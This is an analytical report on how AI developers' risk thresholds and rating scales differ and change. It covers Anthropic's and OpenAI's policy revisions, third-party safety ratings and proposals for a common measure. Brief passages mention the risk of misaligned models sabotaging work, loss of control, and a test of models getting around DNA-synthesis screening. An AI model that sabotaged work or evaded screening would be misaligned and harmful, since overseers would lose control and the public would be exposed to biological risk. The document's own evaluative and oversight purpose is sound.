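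Tests of models don't show how likely an attack is to succeed, because they mostly measure knowledge and planning. An attack also depends on physical work and practical skill, and its overall success rate is the product of the success rates of its stages. Suppose four stages have success rates of 50%, 10%, 20% and 10%, which gives 0.1% overall. If a model raised the first stage, planning, to 100%, the overall rate would only double to 0.2%. Raising one of the 10% stages to 50% instead would increase the overall rate fivefold, to 0.5%.

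That reasoning can also understate the risk. If attackers could get through a stage by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, their chance of getting through that stage would be about 27%. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and specialized design tools to weaken some of the physical barriers.

Trials in which people write plans with and without a model's help come closest to testing the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, expert plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences could be noise. Even a precise ratio could not be used to calculate the missing success rate, because a plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely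 to work.

The result is a list of missing evidence. Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate a range for each stage separately, with and without AI, and combine the ranges by simulation. Until someone does this with a method that several companies accept, a dollar or casualty figure for biological risk would mostly reflect guesswork.

### Why AI research needs a different measure

The risk from automated AI research can't be calculated by multiplying estimates along a single path to harm. Faster progress could worsen cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control at once, and there are no past cases to learn from. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress, which already appears in the companies' thresholds.

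Three months at OpenAI's threshold of fivefold progress would produce the same amount of extra progress as a year at Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the normal rate produces 24 months' worth, so each produces 12 months' worth more than usual. Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either threshold.

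Anterola and colleagues chose progress at five times the trend for at least three months as the common measure. They apply it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 a little over four months later. That is an improvement of 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 points a year for earlier Claude models. The new rate is 2.7 times the earlier one, well short of five times.

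The calculation is easy to check, but the answer depends heavily on the earlier trend, which here comes from only two models. If the true trend had been 8 points a year, the ratio would have exceeded five. The scores also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company used more computing power. Because the index counts points instead of deaths or dollars, a reader can't rank a result of 2.7 against $67.9 billion of cybercrime.

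## Checking whether a choice of scale has lowered a risk rating

A company can lower a model's risk rating by making the model safer or by changing how it rates the model. The new rating looks the same either way, so a reader has to check the scale as well as the result. The table lists six ways a rating can fall while the risk stays the same, and gives invented examples.

| Way | Example | Sign that reveals it |
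| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting one risk into several | A company with a 1% limit divides a 3% risk into four parts of 0.75% | The company applies the limit to each part and gives no total |
| Moving or removing a boundary | "High" now starts at 2% instead of 1%, so a model at 1.5% drops to "medium" | The boundary changed, but the estimate for the model did not |
| Changing the baseline | A company compares its model with a rival's newest one instead of with the tools of 2021 | "Marginal" or "additional" risk appears without an absolute figure |
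| Choosing the more lenient of two documents | A company with cut-offs of 50 deaths and 2,000 deaths reports "no severe risk" from an attack that could kill 300 people | The claim does not name the document it relies on |
| Rewording a threshold that a model has met | "Helps experts" becomes "replaces experts" | The old wording gives a different answer for the same model |
| Relying on undefined overall judgment | A panel finds a model acceptable "on balance" | The company names no result that would have changed the verdict |

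An honest company might do any of these things, for example splitting a risk to estimate it better or rewording a threshold that harmless models met. Each sign is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

### Splitting a risk

Suppose a policy forbids releasing a model if any scenario has more than a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A model has a 3% chance per year of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack, so it fails. The company then splits the cyberattack scenario into four, covering attacks on power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks. Each has a 0.75% chance per year, so the model now passes.

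The model is as dangerous as before. The chance of at least one attack in a year is exactly 3% if no two can happen in the same year, and 2.97% if they are independent. Splitting the risk into 30 scenarios of 0.1% each would put the model under a limit of 0.2% per scenario. A limit on each scenario therefore restricts nothing unless someone else decides what counts as a scenario.

Applying the limit to the total risk fixes this. The EU's Code of Practice requires a decision on each risk and on overall risk, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires an overall assessment in every Risk Report. Neither sets a numerical limit for the total.

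### Comparisons with competitors

A changed baseline can be hard to challenge because several policies allow it. Suppose either company A's model or company B's model alone would create a 2% chance per year of some attack. Together they create a 2.2% chance, since most attackers need only one model. Each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points, given that the other's model exists. The two claims add up to 0.4 points, leaving 1.8 points that neither company accounts for.

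Anthropic's rule on competitors has become broader with each major version. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces the changes. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third, in force since February 2026, Anthropic makes weaker commitments by default and promises stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

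Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this an excuse for taking back a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

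Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favorably. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. As a partial safeguard against this, Anthropic promises in the newer policy to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. Readers can check whether a Risk Report does this.

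### OpenAI's change from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, dropped the low and medium levels of the 2023 framework. The company released o3 and o4-mini the next day.

OpenAI's shorter scale can hide an increase in risk below the High threshold. A model that rose from low to medium got a new label under the old scale, but under the new scale it is below High both before and after the rise. OpenAI says it made the change to have two clear thresholds tied to specific commitments, which is plausible because the lower levels triggered no safeguards.

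Removing the levels below High can't by itself lower a High model's rating. The rating would fall only if OpenAI also made High harder to reach, so an auditor should rate o3 under both the 2023 and 2025 definitions of High. If the two ratings match, the change gave readers less information but did not lower o3's rating.

The same update added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before using the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed. It must also meet the conditions on overall risk and disclosure, and keep its protection stronger than the rival's.

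These conditions may restrict OpenAI less than they seem to. If a rival's model already gives attackers what they need, almost any release by OpenAI adds little risk. OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards each time a rival does and still keep them slightly better than the rival's. The requirement to announce an adjustment is the easiest to enforce, because weaker safeguards without an announcement are a breach. If there is an announcement, the auditor should ask for evidence that attackers could use the rival's model instead, including evidence that it was available to the same people at a similar cost.

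### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic put off its decision on a cyber threshold for 16 months and then stopped discussing it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, notes that Anthropic thought cyber capabilities required "significant investigation". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still listed them under "ongoing assessment". These included finding new chains of unknown software flaws and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic planned to decide on a threshold and safeguards in a later version.

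The February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi reports that the model fully succeeded 72% of the time in a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. thezvi also complains that cyber was still missing from the list of risks "despite Mythos".

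Critics could say that Anthropic removed the cyber category just before it would have mattered, and the rewrite gave no reason for removing it. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have concluded that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they point out that cyber was never a formal category. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to, which a company trying to avoid safeguards would probably not have done.

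Dated records of the decision to remove the category and of the first internal results showing Mythos Preview's capabilities would help settle the matter. If the decision came first, the results can't have been the reason for it. If the results came first, Anthropic would still need to explain why it removed the category instead of defining a threshold.

### Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The card shows the old and new wording side by side.

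| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | May 2026 | Effect on a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help | "Significantly help" | Substitute for scarce human expertise | Harder to meet |
| Severity | Damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Easier to meet |
| Actor | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
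| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | More definite |

The May wording makes it harder in some ways, and easier in others, for a model to count as significant help. The harder requirement probably matters more at present. A model that saves a team of experts several months could count under the April wording, but under the May wording it counts only if the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of the world's leading specialists.

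The April wording could cover a model speeding up weapons development by people who already have expertise, but the May wording mostly leaves this out. The difference matters because, in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about how much the model might speed up such work.

Anthropic calls the new text a clarification of what it always intended and believes that its earlier arguments that its models were below the threshold work under either wording. For Mythos Preview, those arguments were based on the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that a model can replace a leading specialist, but less persuasive reasons to doubt that it can significantly help a team that has its own experts.

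In August, thezvi predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model was obviously dangerous but below the threshold, thezvi expected the developer to act as if it had crossed. On this view, companies try to follow the purpose of a threshold rather than its text. That may produce sensible decisions, but outsiders would have trouble predicting them from the text.

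An evaluator could test this directly by giving the same experts the evidence on one model and asking them to apply both the April wording and the revised wording. If they find the model below the threshold under both, the result supports Anthropic's explanation. If the model meets only the April threshold, the revision lowered the rating, and Anthropic would have to show that the April wording covered a harmless model.

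Anthropic followed a better practice elsewhere in the same card. In a test of RNA sequence design, it found that new measures distinguished better between recent models. It added them but kept judging the model against the original benchmarks, so readers can still compare the results with earlier cards.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In 2025 it had two levels. The first covered models that could replace an entry-level remote researcher, and the second those that could dramatically speed up progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the first level, but admitted that ruling that level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

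Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level and kept a version of the higher one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also stopped promising an "affirmative case", the explanation required at the lower level of how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

Anthropic removed a level soon after finding it hard to rule out, which is the most suspicious sequence in the public record. But Anthropic itself reported the difficulty. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the lower level did not apply to that model, but it wrote the report to that level's standard anyway so that it would not have to rely on subjective assessments of the model's capabilities.

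Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed the remaining threshold on July 8. Previously, progress had to be double the rate expected without significant help from AI. Now progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help.

Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year. The easy improvements are now gone, so it would rise by only 5 without AI's help, but with that help it still rises by 10. The model meets the earlier test of speed because progress is double what it would be without AI. It fails the July test because progress is not double the old rate of 10.

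Anthropic argues coherently that the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and that a steady rate gives little reason to expect acceleration. Sixteen days later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. To show that the revision did not change this result, Anthropic could publish its estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, so that readers could apply the earlier test too.

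### Verdicts that depend on judgment

Rewording a scale matters less if the company never had to apply the original wording strictly. Anthropic's 2024 policy replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Both are real problems, but fixed tests let outsiders know in advance what result would count as failure.

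*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, shows that a verdict based on judgment can be reasonable but still hard to check. The reviewers agree that the model is unlikely to meet the novel-weapons threshold, but they find that the verdict depends too heavily on subjective evaluations by a few experts and that one automated test may not have brought out the model's full ability.

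Judgment also affects which results count. One test in the Opus 4.8 card measured whether models could get around screening by companies that make DNA. The automated grader found that Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the grader wrongly penalized Mythos Preview, and it does not use the test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This explanation may well be right, but an auditor should still ask whether the company looks as hard for errors in results that make a model seem safe.

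### How much timing can show

| Date of change | Change | Model that followed | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI reduces four levels to two and adds its competitor clause | o3 and o4-mini | 1 |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic exempts more insiders from its security standard | Claude Opus 4 | 8 |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops cyber and the lower research level | Claude Mythos Preview | 42 |
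| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic clarifies its research threshold | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic narrows its research threshold | Claude Opus 5 | 16 |

The May 2025 change was to a safeguard rather than a threshold. Anthropic's stronger security standard, ASL-3, had to stop some employees from stealing a model's weights, and Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from that requirement. Anthropic explains that its weapons scenarios involve many people with access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that, around the same time, the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises with the launch of Opus 4.

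Frequent releases make short gaps between a change and the next launch almost unavoidable, even though the gaps look damning. Between April 7 and July 24, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 with Fable 5, and Opus 5, or about one launch every four weeks. If the launches had been evenly spaced, a change made on a random day would have come, on average, about two weeks before the next launch.

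The direction of the changes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even honest companies would loosen their rules more often than they tighten them. They notice that a rule is too strict when a seemingly harmless model triggers it, but nothing prompts them to fix a lenient rule until something goes wrong. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, six loosenings in a row would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Since honest corrections favor loosening, the actual probability is higher.

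In 2024, for example, Anthropic loosened a testing rule after breaking it. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. But it disclosed the breach itself and gave a sensible reason for the change, which was to avoid rushed work.

### Ratings that were stricter than the evidence required

Companies have also rated models more strictly than their evidence required. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* confirms that both Opus 4 and its successor had them "as a precautionary measure".

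Similarly, in August 2025 OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. This was four months after OpenAI changed to a two-level scale, so it did not use the shorter scale to avoid a High rating in this case.

Results for Opus 4.8 were also mixed. It scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long tests of virology skills, and Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. The company applied its safeguards against non-novel weapons anyway. It says that once the safeguards are in place, it may spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Applying safeguards without a clear result removes much of the incentive to manipulate the rating, but readers may never learn whether the model crossed the threshold.

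Most of these precautions were affordable. Anthropic writes that it could introduce ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the protections for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It considered defining those levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Instead, it moved the most demanding protections into its recommendations for the industry. The precautionary ratings therefore show that companies will accept a stricter level when they can afford it, but they are weaker evidence that companies would accept a level that would stop a release.

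OpenAI's treatment of Astra is stronger evidence, because the company paused some training before it had confirmed the Critical rating.

### Whether anyone has gamed a scale

No public evidence establishes that a company deliberately changed a scale to lower a rating. Companies do have an incentive to do so, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, which could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Several changes also made thresholds harder to meet, but each has a plausible innocent explanation, and the records that would show intent are internal.

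An auditor with access to those records can go further than a reader of public documents:

1. Collect every version of the policy, including footnotes, and list the changes next to the dates of model tests and releases.
2. Rate the current model under the previous version. If the result differs, ask the company to justify the change using evidence about harm.
3. Add up all the scenarios for each risk, and compare the total with the company's limit.
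4. Ask for an absolute figure beside every marginal one, and rate the model again using the oldest baseline the company has used.
5. Apply every severity cut-off that the company has published, and name the document behind each result.
6. Find out when staff first proposed each change and when they first saw the results for the next model.
7. Ask which test results would have changed the verdict, and whether anyone wrote this down before the tests.
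8. List the results that the company discounted, and check whether it discounted reassuring ones as readily as worrying ones.
9. Compare the safeguards before and after each change. If only the label changed, the main damage is to comparisons with other models. If the safeguards became weaker too, the change may have increased the risk itself.

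## What can and cannot be compared between companies

Even if no company ever changed a scale to improve a rating, readers would still want to know whose model is riskier. Few claims of that kind have good support today. Much of the confusion comes from treating four different comparisons as one:

- **Whether a policy contains an element**, such as a condition for halting development. Different scales hardly matter here, because the answer is yes or no.
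- **How good a policy is.** A rater can put every company on one scale, but the result depends on the rater's criteria and weights.
- **What a model can do on a shared test.** The companies' own scales don't matter if testers treat every model the same way.
- **How much risk remains after safeguards.** Different scales spoil this comparison almost completely, and it is the one most people have in mind when they call a model "riskier".

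### Whether a policy contains an element

In December 2025, METR checked twelve company policies for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, but only seven include tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. METR also lists the threats each policy covers. Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's cover manipulation.

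Policies that address the same topic can make very different commitments. All twelve policies address accountability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the same twelve companies 0% for internal audit. Sometimes it is debatable whether a policy contains a commitment at all. METR does not count xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. The other study gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting, the joint highest score, but called the commitment heavily hedged because xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down.

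### How good a policy is

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to grade the policies. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low totals were likely from the start.

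Scores for defining a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the other nine companies less than 10% each. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI's figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is only a severity cut-off.

A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the study's four categories. That category contains most of what a reader needs to compare likelihood and severity, so the problem extends beyond a few companies.

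The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence runs through June 3, 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The table shows the five companies that appear in both exercises.

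| Company | SaferAI total | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index overall score (maximum 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The raters have scales of their own, and these don't match either. Anthropic's B- for its framework sounds respectable, while 34% would be an F in most American schools. (The two exercises rated different editions of Anthropic's policy, which may explain part of the gap.)

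SaferAI weighted its four categories equally. If risk analysis and evaluation counted double, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.2% to 31.6%. If risk treatment counted double instead, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. Such changes alter the order of companies only where their scores are close.

The institute set no fixed weights for indicators within a domain, so each expert decided which mattered most. It then averaged the six domains equally, so information sharing counts as much as risk assessment. The indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither indicator measures how dangerous a model is, though both may be reasonable to reward.

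**Agreement between raters.** At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the categories and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This is weaker evidence of agreement than if several people had scored separately without seeing each other's scores, but the team published its reasons for every score, so anyone can challenge them.

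The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether its experts agreed. This uncertainty matters when a score is close to the boundary between two grades. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 in the July 2026 edition, which lists the grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The drop is too small to show whether OpenAI became less safe. If five experts graded a domain and one of them lowered OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would fall by 0.03. The panel also gained a member between the editions, and the institute added two indicators.

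The two exercises rank the companies' frameworks in nearly the same order, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right. The institute's own experts did the grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for that domain. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third in SaferAI's study with 24%.

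### Whether a good policy means a safer model

A high score for a company's policy is weak evidence that its models are low-risk. SaferAI's researchers checked whether commitments exist, not whether they are well designed, so a company could score well for having a threshold even if it is far too high. They also did not check whether companies keep their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

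A more basic problem is that a company can deserve a better grade than another and still cause more harm. Suppose company A's model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year without safeguards, and A's safeguards prevent 90% of it. Company B's weaker model would cause $5 million, and B does nothing. A deserves the better grade, but its model still causes $10 million of expected harm a year, twice as much as B's.

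Nobody has measured which company's models do more harm, so the grades in the Future of Life Institute's index might rank companies in the wrong order on harm. Anthropic got the highest score, but it also built Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. DeepSeek got an F, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led paper, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, without grading the companies. It also found that thresholds are usually tied to risk only implicitly, and that it is unclear whether the levels match equal combinations of severity and probability. Three of the researchers are from SaferAI, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

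That doubt also applies within a company. OpenAI has a High level for both biology and cybersecurity, but its definitions don't show that the two are equally risky.

Aviation offers an example of a comparable limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite a maximum of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Because the limit has a defined harm, a number and a unit, a regulator can hold two manufacturers to it without needing to know how either defines "severe".

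### Shared wording about biological weapons

The best evidence that companies are converging is *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It compares the thresholds of six members and describes an emerging consensus around one question, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

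Six competing companies all treat help for non-experts as a serious warning sign, which is real progress. But the details of their 2025 thresholds differed.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic science or technical backgrounds | "Significantly" | Online resources of 2023 |
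| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly" | None stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Sufficient" to succeed at complex work | Tools currently available |
| Microsoft, High | For known threats, a medium-skilled person, such as one with a science education | "Meaningful" | None stated |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" | Tools of 2021 |

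A biology graduate could count as a "novice" at OpenAI and as "medium-skilled" at Microsoft. Of the six versions, only Anthropic's had a time limit, which allowed an attacker up to a year.

To turn any of these sentences into a test, a company has to choose the participants, the time they get, the tasks, and the result that counts as "significant". With only two reasonable options for each choice, there are 16 possible tests. Two companies could run different tests on the same model, get opposite results, and both describe their results accurately in the consensus wording.

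The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the undefined word "significant" may make it harder to compare safety benchmarks between organizations. It lists five abilities worth testing, such as helping to acquire materials or troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but says it is still unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. A company could therefore publish its results for all five abilities without readers being able to predict whether it will conclude that its model has crossed the threshold.

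The shared wording didn't last long either. By December 2025, METR was quoting a newer Google DeepMind threshold that replaced "a mass casualty event" with "expected harm at severe scale".

Companies agree even less on how severe a harm must be to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that every forum member covers at least two of three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behavior. But it finds no standard numerical definition of severity. It gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage, while OpenAI, a forum member, sets its cut-off at hundreds of billions. The forum also leaves open whether companies should measure risk against a fixed point in the past or against other models on the market.

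So far, then, the companies have agreed on what to look for, but not on how to measure it.

### What models can do on a shared test

Shared tests avoid most of these problems, as long as the conditions match. For a fair comparison, each model needs the same tools, time and computing budget, and safeguards must be either on for all the models or off for all.

Comparing models also requires enough runs. If one model's true success rate is 30% and another's is 60%, testers need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The UK AI Security Institute's early tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview used only ten.

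Scores on shared safety benchmarks can be compared between companies, but they measure a model's behavior rather than its capability. The Future of Life Institute uses four sets of these benchmarks, which cover behavior such as refusing harmful requests and staying honest under pressure. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it for someone who gets around the refusal, so a good score is evidence about the safeguard but provides little evidence of what the model could do without it.

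The benchmark scores are also more useful than the institute's grade for "current harms", which combines them with lawsuits, privacy, military work and other matters. One company could get a low grade because of its benchmark results and another because of its military contracts.

xAI's two numerical limits from 2025 show how much depends on who can run a test. The limit on dishonesty uses MASK, a published benchmark, so outsiders can try other companies' models on it. The limit on answering dangerous biology and chemistry questions uses an internal benchmark, according to the Future of Life Institute. A rival's answer rate on its own questions would not be comparable, even if both companies reported exactly 5%.

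Biology has the largest gap. The 2026 index found that no company had run a trial of how much its assessed flagship model helps people cause harm. Companies have run such trials on other models, but each chose its own participants and tasks.

### How much risk remains after safeguards

A shared test measures only a model's abilities, but residual risk also depends on access, safeguards and how many people try to misuse the model.

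Safeguards are particularly hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them. Companies publish some results, including OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, but each company chooses which attacks to test against. If a rival reported 95% on a different set of attacks, its safeguards might be better or the attacks might be easier.

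Outsiders can rarely settle comparisons between companies. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their external testers. Readers have less reason to rely on a test when the company paid the tester, though the test may still be accurate.

Readers can still compare some models without a common scale. Company A's model poses a greater risk of misuse than company B's if it is at least as capable, as easy to obtain and as attractive to attackers, is no better protected, and is clearly riskier in at least one of these respects. This holds whatever units or weights the reader prefers.

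The cyber case from April 2026 comes close to allowing a comparison between companies. GPT-5.5 probably added more risk than the similarly capable Claude Mythos Preview because far more people could use it. This is uncertain because OpenAI's safety filters might have offset some of the effect of wider access.

The method fails when one difference between models raises the risk and another lowers it. A model with downloadable weights is easier to misuse than a restricted one, but it may be several months behind in capability. Deciding which difference matters more requires estimating expected harm, and for most risks that estimate is little better than a guess.

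### Which claims have support today

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's policy has a condition for halting development and B's does not | Usually | A reader can check the current texts, though hedged wording causes disputes |
| A's policy is better than B's | Only if the gap is large | 34% against 8% survives reasonable changes in weights; 34% against 33% does not |
| A's model is better than B's at attacking a particular simulated network | Yes, with matching conditions and enough runs | Both models face the same task and pass mark |
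| A's model poses more risk of cyber misuse than B's | Sometimes | A's model must be no better on capability, access, protection or appeal to attackers, and worse on at least one |
| A's model poses more biological risk than B's | Rarely | Companies share a form of words but no test of how much a model helps |
| A's model is riskier because A rates it High and B gives its model no such rating | No | B may use other levels, or have no threshold for that risk |
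| A's model is riskier because A calls its risk "low" and B says "very low" | No | Neither phrase has a shared probability, severity or time period |
| A's model is riskier overall | Almost never | A's model would have to be worse for every kind of harm, or the reader would have to weigh cyberattacks against pandemics and loss of control |

A company that advertises its model as safer than a rival's cannot show this without a common measure of residual risk. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts accused companies of making such claims when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. That may be true, but showing it would require the same measure.

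## Choosing or writing a common scale

There are four main ways to get a common measure. Companies could agree on a minimum threshold, a regulator could set a numerical limit on risk, a government could define hazard levels, or someone could publish a table that converts between the existing scales. A conversion table would leave every company's ratings as they are, while the other options would require companies to adopt something new.

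### A shared minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. For cyberattacks, a regulator or industry body would set a limit on added harm, use a risk model to estimate which capabilities would exceed it, and choose a public test that indicates those capabilities. Any model that scored above a chosen mark on the test would need safeguards. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

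A floor would fill gaps such as Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold. It would also help make protection more consistent across companies, which they acknowledge is a problem. Google DeepMind writes, in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, that its framework reduces risk effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for automated AI research that covers the wording used by the three largest developers. For cyberattacks, they think a shared floor is possible at OpenAI's High level but not yet at Critical. They propose no floor for biological weapons.

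A fixed test also becomes outdated quickly, as happened with the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in 2026. An old test can still trigger safeguards, but once every new model passes it, it no longer shows which models are more dangerous.

Developers normally want high scores on public tests, but here a low score would save them the cost of safeguards. A company could get a low score by giving its model poor tools or too little time. An independent tester with a fixed computing budget would therefore be as important as the test itself.

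### Numerical limits on likelihood and severity

A numerical limit would apply directly to the harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

They argue that such limits would let a company treat different risks consistently. If limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons both use expected deaths, the company can set them at the same level, whereas two capability thresholds might accidentally allow very different amounts of risk. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to see an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. And because a limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

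Other industries have used such limits for decades. The figures below come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Activity | Harm | Limit | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Per plant per year |
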